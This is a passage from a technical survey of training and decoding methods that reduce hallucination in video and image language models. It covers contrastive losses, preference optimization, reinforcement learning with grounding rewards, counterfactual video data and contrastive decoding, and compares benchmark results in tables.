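| Cross-entropy and whole-caption contrast | 34.8 | 25.5 |
| With object contrast | 36.7 | 28.9 |
| With action contrast | 37.0 | 29.9 |
| With self-written false captions | 37.9 | 30.0 |

The first row has the same averages as cross-entropy alone, which suggests that comparing a video with randomly chosen captions adds little, although a variant of the score that accepts synonyms shows a gain of two to three points. Matching individual objects helps most. The self-written false captions, which give the method its name, add 0.9 points for objects and 0.1 for actions. They worked better than captions from GPT-4o in a direct comparison, but nothing in the ablation suggests they are the main source of improvement.

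On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a stronger model, the object score for overall captions fell from 44.3 to 42.1 but rose on the variant that accepts synonyms. The action score improved on both variants.

### Training a model to correct false descriptions

A model can also be trained to correct false captions. *Can Hallucination Correction Improve Video-Language Alignment?* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces HACA, which trains a model to judge whether a caption accurately describes a video and, if it doesn't, to write a corrected version. HACA uses ordinary cross-entropy instead of a contrastive loss. The idea is that a correction shows the model what is wrong with the caption, which a "no" alone doesn't.

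A model can copy most words in a correction from the false caption, so only the changed words provide new information. Sometimes it can predict even those without the video. In one training example, the false caption says people walk off "before" someone enters, and the correction is "after". Given that the caption is wrong, a model could guess "after" from the text alone. A wrong colour is harder to correct this way because there are many alternatives.

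As a control, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on yes-or-no answers alone, with the same amount of data (about 115,500 examples for each model). The table gives results for Video-LLaVA.

| Training | VELOCITI | SSv2-Temporal | SSv2-Events | MSRVTT-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 13.8 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Yes or no | 62.3% | 17.5 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Yes or no, with correction | 64.8% | 19.5 | 9.1 | 3.4 |

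VELOCITI tests whether a model gives the true caption of a video a higher probability of "yes" than a false one. Random choice gets 50% and people get 94.4%. Both captions go with the same video, so a model might score better by using differences in their wording. The two SSv2 tests are more informative because they keep the text the same and change the video. The model ranks clips by how well they fit a description of an action. The correction task raised these scores by 2.0 and 1.6 points over the control. A preference for certain wordings can't produce that gain, so the gain is some evidence that the model uses the video better. The scores remain low, however (random ranking gets 7.3 and 3.3).

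On MSRVTT-QA (scored from 0 to 5), correction also prevented most of the damage that yes-or-no training did to ordinary question answering. It didn't help with the order of events. On VELOCITI's reversed-order questions, accuracy with correction was 54.5%, compared with 57.3% for the control and 56.0% for the original model.

None of these tests measures how often the model makes false statements in its own answers, which it can do even when it correctly rejects a false caption. In the paper's opening example, the true caption says a woman is bending down to grab something, and the false one says she is standing up. HACA rejects the false caption but "corrects" it to say that she is lying down.

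### DreamRealm: an image for every wrong answer

The methods so far teach a model that an answer is false for a given video or image. *DreamRealm* (Cui, Chai and colleagues, November 2026) also shows the model an image for which the same answer is true. If a model wrongly says that a small red block is large, an image editor enlarges the block so that "large" becomes the correct answer to the same question. The method is for still images, but it is the clearest recent test of the second design.

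They collected likely wrong answers from Qwen3.5-9B by sampling repeatedly and by listing alternatives, such as other colours or numbers. They then had GPT-Image-2 edit each picture as little as possible to make the wrong answer true. A second model checked each edited image without seeing the intended answer, and people reviewed the images that passed. Of the 96,320 answers that reached editing, 28,960 produced an approved image.

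The training loss uses a table of scores like the one for the wok and the sink, with a row for each image and a column for each answer. A score is the average log-probability of the answer's words. The loss has three parts:

loss = 0.5 × row loss + 0.5 × column loss + supervised loss

The row loss compares answers for one image, and the column loss compares images for one answer. Both depend only on differences between scores, so lowering every score by 10 would leave them unchanged while making every answer, including the correct one, extremely improbable. The supervised loss, which is ordinary training on the matching pairs, counters this by raising the probability of the correct answer.

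| Training | HallusionBench | MMVP pairs | MMHal-Bench errors | Descriptions with a false object | CV-Bench-2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 63.3% | 47.9% | 30.3% | 82.2% |
| DreamRealm loss, original images only | 61.8% | 62.7% | 35.4% | 11.0% | 79.6% |
| Supervised loss, all images | 73.2% | 68.7% | 35.4% | 12.3% | 82.9% |
| DreamRealm loss, all images | 78.2% | 74.7% | 27.1% | 8.7% | 82.9% |

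The second row is close to the first design, because without edited images the method can only compare answers. It cut the share of descriptions with a false object by almost two thirds, but accuracy fell by nine points on HallusionBench, which includes questions about altered images. A model can evidently learn to avoid false objects without getting better at using the image. The full training set is larger, so the difference between the second and fourth rows isn't due to the changed images alone.

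The third row uses the same data as the fourth, so it is the right control for the loss. Supervised learning accounts for 18.0 points of the 21.7-point drop in false objects, as one would expect if guessing from text already fails on the edited images. The contrastive terms matter more on HallusionBench, where they account for 5.1 of the 7.3 points gained, and on MMVP, which asks the same question about two similar images and requires both answers to be right. Some of these differences rest on few examples. The contrastive terms prevented eight errors on the 96 questions in MMHal-Bench and added nine correct pairs out of 150 on MMVP.

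Cui and colleagues did not test the row and column losses separately. Their results show that the two losses help when used together, but not whether comparing images adds anything to comparing answers once the training data includes the edited images.

Choosing edits to match the model's own errors also seems to help. With edits not aimed at those errors, HallusionBench accuracy was 69.4%, slightly lower than without the training. With edits based only on errors the model had made, accuracy was 73.9%, and adding edits based on other likely errors raised it to 78.2%. These training sets may differ in size as well as content.

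Accuracy improved less on new edited images of the same kind as those in training than on original images. It rose from 62.2% to 64.4% on the edited images and from 66.4% to 70.8% on the originals. If the method had mainly taught the model to notice the altered details, accuracy on the edited images should have risen at least as much.

There is little evidence on general ability. The score on CV-Bench-2D, which tests basic visual skills such as counting and judging positions, rose by 0.7 points. Among other models trained on the same images, it fell by about 0.2 points for Gemma 4 and InternVL3.5. None of the six benchmarks tests long conversations or reasoning beyond the picture.

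### Changed videos in a conversation

More than half of DreamRealm's approved images are for counting questions, and only 148 of the 28,960 are for questions about actions. An action is harder to change in a video because the edit has to stay consistent from frame to frame. Pairs of real clips like those in VidHalluc, which look alike but show different actions, would need no editing.

Altering the video can make the earlier conversation in a dialogue false, a problem that doesn't arise with single questions. Suppose an editor changes the bedroom clip so that the box lands on the bed, and the question is where it lands. If the earlier conversation mentions the box hitting the wall, that statement is false for the altered clip. Correcting it would give the model a text clue to which clip it is watching, and the text part of the score would no longer cancel. The history would have to be true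 of both clips, or the training would have to include false histories on purpose and reward the model for following the video instead.

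## Preference and reinforcement learning that reward use of the video

Preference optimization trains an already trained model further on pairs of answers, so that the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the better ones more probable. Neither method requires the model to use the video. Some researchers have therefore added a term that rewards the model for relying on the video, while others have changed the training data so that guessing from text fails.

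### How preference training can bypass the video

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the most common form of preference optimization. Each training example has a video v, a question q, a preferred answer a⁺ and a rejected answer a⁻. The loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [r(v, a⁺) − r(v, a⁻)]), with r(v, a) = log [P(a | v, q) / P₀(a | v, q)]

Here P is the model in training, P₀ is a frozen copy from before training, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The quantity r is how much training has raised an answer's log-probability. The constant β, often 0.1, controls how far the model moves from the frozen copy.

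Suppose the question is where the woman in the bedroom tosses the box. The preferred answer is "towards the wall" and the rejected one is "onto the bed". A model that ignores the video gives each answer the same probability whether the input is the original clip or one in which the box lands on the bed.

| Answer, for either clip | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| "towards the wall" | 0.30 | 0.90 |
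| "onto the bed" | 0.60 | 0.006 |

Training has raised the first log-probability by 1.10 and lowered the second by 4.61. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.45, although the model still ignores the video and now gives the wrong answer for the second clip. If the preferred answers in a dataset share some feature of wording, a model can lower its loss on most of the dataset this way.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, found evidence with still images that preference training may not teach a model to use visual input. They trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. The model trained without images did as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better, on MMHal-Bench's open-ended questions about photographs.

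### Preferring the same answer under the right image

To fix this, Wang and colleagues added a second comparison that keeps the answer fixed and changes the image. The rejected image v⁻ is a random crop covering less than 20% of the original:

image loss = −log σ(β × [r(v, a⁺) − r(v⁻, a⁺)])

As with the contrastive loss across videos, a model that ignores the visual input can't lower this loss. In the bedroom example, both values of r are 1.10, so the loss stays at 0.69.

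They also added an anchor, −log σ(β × r(v, a⁺)), which penalizes the model if the preferred answer becomes less probable than it was before training. DPO allows this drop because its loss depends only on the difference in r between the two answers.

The table shows the effect of each addition on Bunny. The first two columns are from MMHal-Bench, and the last is from Object HalBench, in which models describe photographs.

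| Training | Score (0 to 6) | Answers with a hallucination | Descriptions with a false object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO and image comparison | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| DPO, anchor and image comparison | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

The image comparison helps more than the anchor, but the two together raise the score by more than their separate gains combined. This may be because a model can satisfy the image comparison just by making the answer less probable for the crop, while the anchor pushes the answer's probability up for the full image.

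Almost half of the improvement over DPO on MMHal-Bench comes from questions with a false premise, which make up an eighth of the test. The score on these questions rose from 1.50 to 4.17. This is encouraging for dialogue, where a false statement in the conversation can override the visual input, but the result is based on only 12 questions. The score on questions about an object's attributes fell slightly, from 3.25 to 3.08.

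Bunny also mentioned fewer of the objects in a picture, 67.4% on the AMBER benchmark compared with 74.1% after DPO, so some of its hallucinations may have disappeared because it named fewer things. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are better evidence that the training reduces hallucination. Its share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 34.7% before training to 24.5%, while the share of objects it mentioned rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.4%.

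A small crop is also easy to recognize as damaged, so a model could lower the image loss by giving less specific answers whenever a picture looks cropped, without checking what a normal picture shows. Crops still worked better than unrelated photographs as the rejected images. With crops, 27.0% of Bunny's descriptions contained a false object, compared with 40.7% with unrelated photographs. Wang and colleagues suggest that unrelated photographs are too easy to tell apart from the correct image.

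### Preference pairs for video

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to video in *VistaDPO*. They annotated 3,878 videos by hand to produce about 7,200 questions with preferred and rejected answers, and marked the relevant moments and objects. Besides comparing answers, their loss compares the right video with an unrelated one, the relevant segment with another segment, and a key frame with a copy in which the important object is masked. Another term compares individual words.

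They tested Video-LLaVA, a 7-billion-parameter video model, on VideoHallucer's paired questions.

| Training | Pairs right |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8% |
| Ordinary DPO on the new data | 38.1% |
| Comparison of answers, with two kinds of rejected answer | 39.8% |
| With comparison of whole videos | 46.6% |
| With comparison of segments | 49.4% |
| With comparison of objects and words | 54.3% |

Ordinary DPO on the new data accounts for 20.3 of the 36.5 points gained, and the changes to the loss account for the other 16.2. Of these changes, comparing whole videos adds the most, at 6.8 points.

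The paper's formula for the video comparison probably contains a misprint. It pairs the preferred answer with the right video and the *rejected* answer with the wrong one. If Huang and colleagues had trained with that formula, a model could lower the loss by learning which wording to prefer, as in ordinary DPO. The formula's listed inputs include only the preferred answer, which suggests they used the same answer for both videos.

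Free-form descriptions improved much less than answers to yes-or-no questions. On EventHallusion, Video-LLaVA's accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 45.9% to 67.2%, but its score for descriptions rose only from 7.6% to 12.1%.

Other preference methods have had mixed results on video. Hound-DPO, an earlier method that compares only answers, raised Video-LLaVA's VideoHallucer score to 29.5% but lowered PLLaVA's from 38.1% to 36.2%. *VADER* reports EventHallusion scores for LLaVA-Video-7B with two newer methods. TPO barely changed the model's accuracy (from 63.57% to 63.33%), while RRPO raised it to 67.97%.

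Good video pairs are hard to find because, as *No Place to Hide* (2026) points out, real videos have fixed storylines and differ in many ways besides the one a researcher wants to test. *CounterVid* therefore generates them. Its pipeline starts from one frame of a real video, proposes several actions that could follow, and generates a clip of each. The clips share the scene, objects and camera position. For questions about the order of events, the pipeline joins the same clips in different orders.

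All the clips are generated, and each is the right video for its own description and the wrong one for another clip's. A model therefore can't benefit from recognizing that a clip looks artificial, as it could with cropped images. Of the 26,167 preference pairs, 70% compare videos and 30% compare answers. The abstract reports substantial gains in recognizing actions and their order, and improvement on most standard video hallucination benchmarks.

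### Group-relative reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning doesn't need prewritten answers if a program can check whether an answer is right. In group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question, and each gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

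If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of the words in the right answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. It also limits the size of each update and usually penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting point.

If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. *FrameGRPO* (2026) notes a further limitation for video, that all the answers in a group come from the same frames and so differ only in their text.

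The reward also doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. A model that correctly guesses that cooking oil goes into a wok gets the same reward as one that bases this answer on the frames. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen a text shortcut, as cross-entropy can.

### Rewarding a difference between full and masked images

In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined 200 wrong answers from a GRPO-trained model on still-image problems, mostly in mathematics and logic. They attributed 67% of the errors to misreading the image, such as assigning a length to the wrong side of a triangle.

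Their method, PAPO, adds a reward for answers that become less probable when part of the image is hidden. For an answer o to question q about image I, training maximizes

GRPO objective + γ × D(P(o | q, I) ‖ P(o | q, I′))

where I′ is the image with 60% of its patches blacked out at random, γ is the weight of the new term, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. D is the average of log [P(o | q, I) / P(o | q, I′)] over answers the model writes for the full image. If an answer has a probability of 0.9 with the full image and 0.3 with the masked one, the logarithm is 1.10. If the answer depends only on the text, it is zero.

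The table gives average accuracy on nine test sets. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, skips questions whose answers are all right or all wrong and drops the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| Model and training | Without PAPO | With PAPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, GRPO | 47.9% | 49.9% |
| 7B, GRPO | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| 3B, GRPO without the starting-point penalty | 50.2% | 53.2% |
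| 7B, GRPO without the starting-point penalty | 61.3% | 61.5% |
| 3B, DAPO | 52.4% | 55.2% |
| 7B, DAPO | 55.0% | 63.2% |
| 7B, DAPO with an entropy penalty | 62.3% | 63.2% |

Wang and colleagues report overall relative improvements of 4.4% to 17.5% for PAPO. The largest is over the 7B DAPO baseline, whose training collapsed. When they stabilized that baseline with an entropy penalty, most of the gap disappeared, and PAPO led by 0.9 points. Removing GRPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model also brought the 7B baseline within 0.2 points of PAPO. The evidence for the 3B model is stronger, because PAPO stays 3.0 points ahead in the same comparison.

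About 60% of the 7B model's gain over ordinary GRPO comes from one test, counting objects in computer-generated scenes, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. The gains on the other eight tests average 1.3 points. Counting objects requires the image, so the improvement may well reflect better perception. But all the tests score short final answers, so they don't measure whether the model makes fewer false statements in its descriptions.

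A model trained to depend on images might also use images that have nothing to do with the question. To check this, Wang and colleagues added pictures of random noise to text-only questions. The 7B model's accuracy was 50.6% with PAPO and 50.8% with GRPO, so PAPO did little or no harm.

### Collapse when the reward is too strong

The logarithm in PAPO's extra term has no upper limit. Lowering an answer's probability under the masked image from 0.3 to 0.03 raises the logarithm from 1.10 to 3.40, even if the model uses the full image no better than before. The estimator printed in the paper grows faster, from 0.9 to 25.6 in the same example.

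Raising γ from 0.005 to 0.02 increased the 3B model's average accuracy from 48.6% to 49.9%. At γ = 0.04, training collapsed and accuracy fell to 34.4%, compared with 47.9% for ordinary GRPO. The 7B model collapsed at γ = 0.02 unless Wang and colleagues added a safeguard.

After the collapse, the 7B model's reasoning included unrelated words and numbers. GPT-4.1-mini rated its answers about 18% less relevant to the question than those of the GRPO model. The difference between full and masked images also varied 8.4 times as much from word to word. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to raise the extra reward by writing highly unpredictable text.

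Blacking out the whole image instead of 60% of it also made collapse come sooner. To prevent collapse, the researchers penalized high entropy in the word probabilities under both the full and the masked image. With this penalty, the 7B model trained normally at γ = 0.02, but the 3B model still collapsed at 0.04. Like the adversary that hid answer information in question vectors, the method works only within a narrow range of weights.

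Some video methods change the reward instead. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one, ArrowRL, which has the model answer the same question about the original video and the video played backwards. A correct answer to the original earns 1 point. Any answer to the original, right or wrong, also earns a 0.25 bonus if it differs from the answer to the reversed video, unless the reversed-video answer is the correct one for the original. A model that guesses correctly from text gives the same answer both times and still earns the full point, so this reward doesn't discourage text shortcuts that work.

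### Removing questions that text can answer

VidGround, a data filter that Zhang and colleagues built with GPT-5-mini, changes which questions the model trains on instead of changing the reward. It kept 181,710 of 263,071 training questions. The model trained on the kept questions beat the one trained on the full set by 4.8, 4.6 and 6.2 points at 16, 32 and 64 frames, but it beat the untrained model by only 2.2, 2.4 and 2.3 points.

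These figures differ because Video-R1, the model trained on all the questions, scored lower than the untrained model. The paper suggests that the text-answerable questions caused the drop, but Video-R1's earlier supervised stage could also explain much of it. In the same comparison, a supervised version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 3.7, 2.9 and 2.1 points below the untrained model at 16, 32 and 64 frames. If Video-R1 started from that version, reinforcement learning on all the questions raised accuracy by 1.1 points at 16 frames and 0.7 at 32, and lowered it only at 64 frames, by 1.8 points.

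Results on the MMVU benchmark support the same conclusion. MMVU accounts for about two thirds of the filtered model's lead at 16 frames, and accuracy on it fell during supervised training, from 60.5% for the untrained model to 51.3%. Video-R1 scored 54.5%.

Other models trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning on different data came closer to the filtered model. One of them, TW-GRPO, scored 0.6 to 1.1 points lower. On the benchmark questions that GPT-5-mini couldn't answer from text, TW-GRPO was slightly ahead at 64 frames, scoring 48.2% to the filtered model's 47.9%.

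### Shortcuts or easy questions

Even if the filter itself caused the gain, it may have worked by removing easy questions. Someone pouring oil into a wok, for example, is easy both to guess and to see. If the model gets such a question right every time, all its advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from it. Removing easy questions would then leave more of the 700 training steps for questions the model can learn from, whether or not the easy ones contained a shortcut.

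The filter also removes some questions that were answered correctly by luck. If every question had four options, random guessing would get 25% right, compared with the 30.9% that the filter removed. Some questions are open-ended, which makes lucky answers rarer, but part of the filter's effect may come from making the dataset smaller.

Zhang and colleagues report no control that separates these explanations. Training on a random subset of the same size would test only the effect of having less data. A more informative control would remove the same number of questions as the filter did, but only ones that the model finds easy with the video and GPT-5-mini can't answer from text. If that helped as much as the filter, the gain would come from removing easy questions rather than shortcuts.

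Their stricter filters provide only weak evidence. These used three models to decide which questions were answerable from text.

| Questions kept | 16 frames | 32 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 181,710 | 56.8% | 58.5% |
| 160,837 | 57.0% | 58.9% |
| 147,850 | 55.7% | 58.2% |

Accuracy at 16 frames fell by 1.3 points from the middle filter to the strictest one, more than half of the original gain over the untrained model. If shortcuts were the main problem, removing more of them should have continued to help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the strictest filter left too little variety, but it removed only about 13,000 more questions than the middle one. Ordinary variation between training runs could be as large as the drop, and the paper doesn't report repeated runs.

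### Training on counterfactual videos

A researcher can keep a question that text can answer and add a video for which the likely answer is wrong. In *Taming Hallucinations*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) edited real videos to show unlikely events, such as an object that vanishes or moves in a physically impossible way. They then wrote questions whose correct answers differ between the original and edited videos.

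The dataset has 104,000 questions for supervised training and 20,000 video pairs for reinforcement learning. Most clips last two to six seconds. A separate test has 600 pairs, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both videos in a pair. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 52.8% of the pairs right before training and 76.8% afterwards, compared with 74.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A comparison of training data shows why the pairs matter.

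| Training data | EventHallusion | Video pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 52.8% |
| Real videos only | 29.4% | 29.0% |
| Edited videos only | 57.5% | 13.1% |
| Both, in pairs | 49.0% | 70.6% |

The model trained only on edited videos does very badly on the pairs. It has probably learned to expect something strange in every video, in which case it would still be relying on a prior. Yet it gets the best EventHallusion score in the table. That benchmark includes many rare events, so a model can apparently do well by favouring unusual answers. The full method's 61.3% on EventHallusion is therefore weaker evidence of grounding than the method's score on the pairs.

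The pair test also has a weakness. The unusual answer always belongs to the edited video, so a model could choose it by detecting traces of editing, without understanding what happened. *CounterVid* avoids this by generating both clips. Accuracy rose by 1 to 6 points on four general benchmarks without these edits, so the training seems to have taught the model more than how to detect edits.

Huang and colleagues also changed the learning rule. The average size of the advantages in a group of answers is 2√(R(1 − R)), where R is the fraction that are correct. For example, if 90% of the answers for the real video and 50% of those for the edited video are correct, the average sizes are 0.6 and 1.0. Their rule rescales both to the midpoint, 0.8, so that each video has the same influence on training.

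The supervised model got 58.7% of the pairs right. Training it further with two standard rules, GRPO and DAPO, raised this to 74.6% and 74.8% respectively. Training the same supervised model with the new rule instead raised it to 76.8%, which is 12 more correct pairs out of 600 than with DAPO.

### Changing the loss and changing the data

Three of these experiments allow a rough comparison of the two approaches. The middle column shows a standard training method on the study's data, and the last column adds the study's changes to the loss or learning rule.

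| Experiment | Before training | Standard method | Changed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| mDPO, still images: answers with a hallucination | 58% | 56% | 42% |
| VistaDPO, video: VideoHallucer pairs right | 17.8% | 38.1% | 54.3% |
| *Taming Hallucinations*, video: original and edited pairs right | 52.8% | 74.8% | 76.8% |

Changing the training method matters most in mDPO and least in *Taming Hallucinations*. A likely reason is that ordinary preference data has only one image for each preferred answer, whereas the paired videos in *Taming Hallucinations* make guessing from text fail even with a standard reward.

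The distinction between loss and data is also less clear than it appears in the table. The image comparison in mDPO adds a term to the loss, but it also requires adding a second, cropped image to every example. A cropped image takes almost no effort to make, while an edited video needs several models to produce and check it. However, the crop only teaches the model to make an answer less probable when evidence is missing, while the edited video also teaches it which answer to give instead.

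## Subtracting the language prior when the answer is generated

Contrastive decoding adjusts a trained model's word probabilities as it generates an answer, without changing the model itself. For each word, the model runs once with the picture or video and once with that input damaged or missing. Words that score well in the second run probably do so because of the text, so the method lowers their scores. Counterfactual VQA subtracted a text-only score in a similar way, but it needed a specially trained branch. Contrastive decoding needs no training, so training with a shortcut penalty is worthwhile only if it works better.

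### The rule and the cut-off

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, introduced the best-known version, VCD, for still images. It damages the picture with random noise. A model gives every candidate word a score, and exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total turns them into probabilities. VCD replaces each score with

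new score = (1 + α) × score with the picture − α × score with the damaged picture

NoLan, which Ren and colleagues built on their finding about language priors, uses the same formula but removes the picture altogether. The usual setting is α = 1, which doubles the first score and subtracts the second.

Suppose a video shows someone pouring oil into the sink, and the answer so far is "she pours the oil into the".

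| Next word | Score with video | Score without | New score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wok" | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 57.4% | 7.5% |
| "sink" | 3.5 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 34.8% | 91.8% |
| "pan" | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 7.8% | 0.6% |

Subtracting the language prior corrects the false object here. In another video, the oil does go into the wok, and a brass tap in the background looks slightly like a trumpet.

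| Next word | Score with video | Score without | New score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wok" | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 87.9% | 25.9% |
| "pan" | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 11.9% | 3.5% |
| "trumpet" | 0.0 | −7.0 | 7.0 | 0.2% | 70.5% |

"Trumpet" is very unlikely given the video, but it is so much less likely given the text alone that the difference between the two scores is large. To stop such words from being chosen, VCD keeps only words whose original probability is at least a tenth of the top word's. This threshold is 8.8% in the second example, which excludes "trumpet". It is 5.7% in the first, which "sink" passes, so the correction still works there.

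The cut-off also limits which errors subtraction can correct. If the model had originally given "sink" less than a tenth of the probability of "wok", VCD could not have chosen "sink". NoLan's formula has no cut-off.

### Doubling the visual evidence

On the logarithmic scale used earlier for the man with glasses, the score with the video is the text's contribution plus the video's. Doubling that score and subtracting the text's contribution once gives the video twice its normal weight and leaves the text at its normal weight, so "subtracting the prior" is a slightly misleading description.

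This correction is exactly right for a model that gives the video half the weight it should. In the glasses example, it raises the probability of "yes" from 38% to the correct 60%. But if the model already used the video properly, the same correction would raise the probability from 60% to 90%. The best α therefore depends on how much a model underuses the video, which may differ from one question to the next.

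A variant called NoLan-Plus sets α separately for each word. It subtracts more when the probabilities with and without the picture are similar, because Ren and colleagues found them more similar when the model was wrong. The formula allows values from 0.8 to 1.6, but the average differences they report give about 1.45 for correct answers and 1.59 for wrong ones, so it hardly distinguishes them. When the probabilities are similar, there is also little difference for a larger α to amplify.

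### Where the gains on yes-or-no questions come from

Ren and colleagues compare NoLan with ordinary sampling, in which the model picks each word at random according to its probabilities. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) also tests the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable word. The table combines accuracy figures from both papers on POPE's questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Each column uses a different method of choosing the absent objects to ask about.

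| Method | Random | Common | Often seen together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.3% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| Sampling with VCD | 87.7% | 85.4% | 80.9% |
| Sampling with NoLan-Plus | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.8% |
| Greedy decoding, no subtraction | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.6% |

Greedy decoding does as well as NoLan-Plus on this test without subtracting the language prior. The two papers' setups may differ slightly, but the result suggests that most of NoLan's gain here comes from making sampling less random.

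An example from Yin and colleagues shows how this can happen. Asked whether a picture contains a cell phone, LLaVA gives the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling sometimes produces the wrong answer. VCD's cut-off removes "yes" because it is less than a tenth as probable as "no". NoLan has no cut-off, but if the text alone favours neither answer, doubling the scores lowers "yes" to 0.9%. Either way, accuracy improves even though the model has extracted no more information from the picture.

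To measure this effect, Yin and colleagues applied the cut-off without the subtraction to photographs from another dataset, GQA. The cut-off alone produced 1.6 of VCD's 2.8 points of improvement on random objects, the easiest set, and over 90% of the improvement on the two harder sets. Their statement that the cut-off explains nearly all the gain therefore holds only for the harder sets.

Under greedy decoding, subtraction changes some answers, mostly from "no" to "yes". LLaVA says "no" more often when the picture is noisy, so subtracting the noisy run pushes its answers towards "yes". Half the correct answers to the random POPE questions are "yes", but LLaVA originally answered "yes" only 39.2% of the time. VCD raised that share to 46.4% and increased accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On a GQA set where the model already said "yes" too often, VCD lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

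Yin and colleagues then tried two methods that have nothing to do with hallucination. Adding an instruction to answer "yes" if possible gave 87.6% on the random questions, and changing every near-tie to "yes" gave 89.6%, more than VCD.

### Replies and further tests

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) supports the critique and extends it to free-form descriptions. The table gives the share of descriptions that mention an object not in the photograph.

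| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with the cut-off alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

VCD includes the cut-off, so the second and third rows differ only in the subtraction. The subtraction makes all three models worse. When Bendre and colleagues replaced it with random numbers of similar size, LLaVA's rate fell to 51.4%.

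VCD pushed LLaVA further towards "yes" on 96.5% of 257 POPE questions to which the model had wrongly answered "yes". The average push was almost as large as on questions where "yes" was right.

The case against SID, which hides the most informative parts of the picture in the second run, is weaker. SID pushes the model towards "yes" by 3.11 on the logarithmic scale when the object is there and by 1.61 when it isn't, so its correction carries some information about whether the object is there. Bendre and colleagues consider the push too weakly related to hallucination to be useful, because whether an answer is a hallucination explains under 3% of the variation in the push. But that share is low partly because only 7% of the answers they analysed were hallucinations.

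*CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. AvisC, a method that uses the model's attention to choose what to alter, raised the share of present objects a model confirmed from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered the share of absent objects it accepted from 8.1% to 7.0%. A shift towards "yes" would have raised both shares. VCD did raise both, the second to 10.4%. However, sampling less randomly also improves both figures, so AvisC's result is convincing only when compared with greedy decoding.

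The same paper gives an exact condition for subtraction to favour a true word over a false one: damaging the picture must lower the true word's score by more than the false word's. Adding random noise to the picture doesn't guarantee this.

### Choosing what to hide in a video

*MACD* (Xiao and Zhou, 2026) tries to hide the video evidence relevant to a particular question. An object detector tracks the objects, and each object and frame gets a mask of adjustable strength. The method then adjusts the masks to make the words of the question as hard as possible for the model to predict. Objects whose removal has a large effect are fully masked, and irrelevant ones are left unmasked. The model answers using VCD's formula and a cut-off, with the masked video as the second input.

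In the paper's example, the question is what a beluga is doing to a child. With the original video, "approaching" scores 7.4 and "vocalizing" 5.0, but after subtraction the model answers that the beluga is vocalizing. For this to happen with α = 1, "approaching" must outscore "vocalizing" by more than 4.8 when the video is masked, twice the original gap. The cut-off must also be looser than VCD's, because "vocalizing" has only 9% of the probability of "approaching" before subtraction.

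Xiao and Zhou report that MACD reduced hallucination on four video benchmarks, including EventHallusion, while accuracy stayed the same or improved. They tested six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Like VCD, MACD uses a cut-off, so it also needs to be compared with a run that keeps the cut-off but leaves out the subtraction.

Adjusting the masks by how well the model predicts the question may work less well in dialogue. "What is the beluga doing to the child?" names both things the model has to look at, but "What does she do with it?" uses only pronouns. If "it" is a box, hiding the box might barely affect how well the model predicts the question. The conversation may also have mentioned the box already, which would let the model predict the word "box" without seeing it in the video.

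### False conversations

Contrastive decoding did little to improve accuracy on MM-Snowball's still-image conversations, in which the text is wrong. Jiang and colleagues compared their own method with six existing ones that need no training. At turn 5, their method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 3.15% to 3.50%, or from 63 to 70 correct answers in 2,000 conversations. None of the other six matched this gain, and VCD did worst, lowering accuracy to 2.75% (55 correct answers). LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy stayed between 0.40% and 0.65%.

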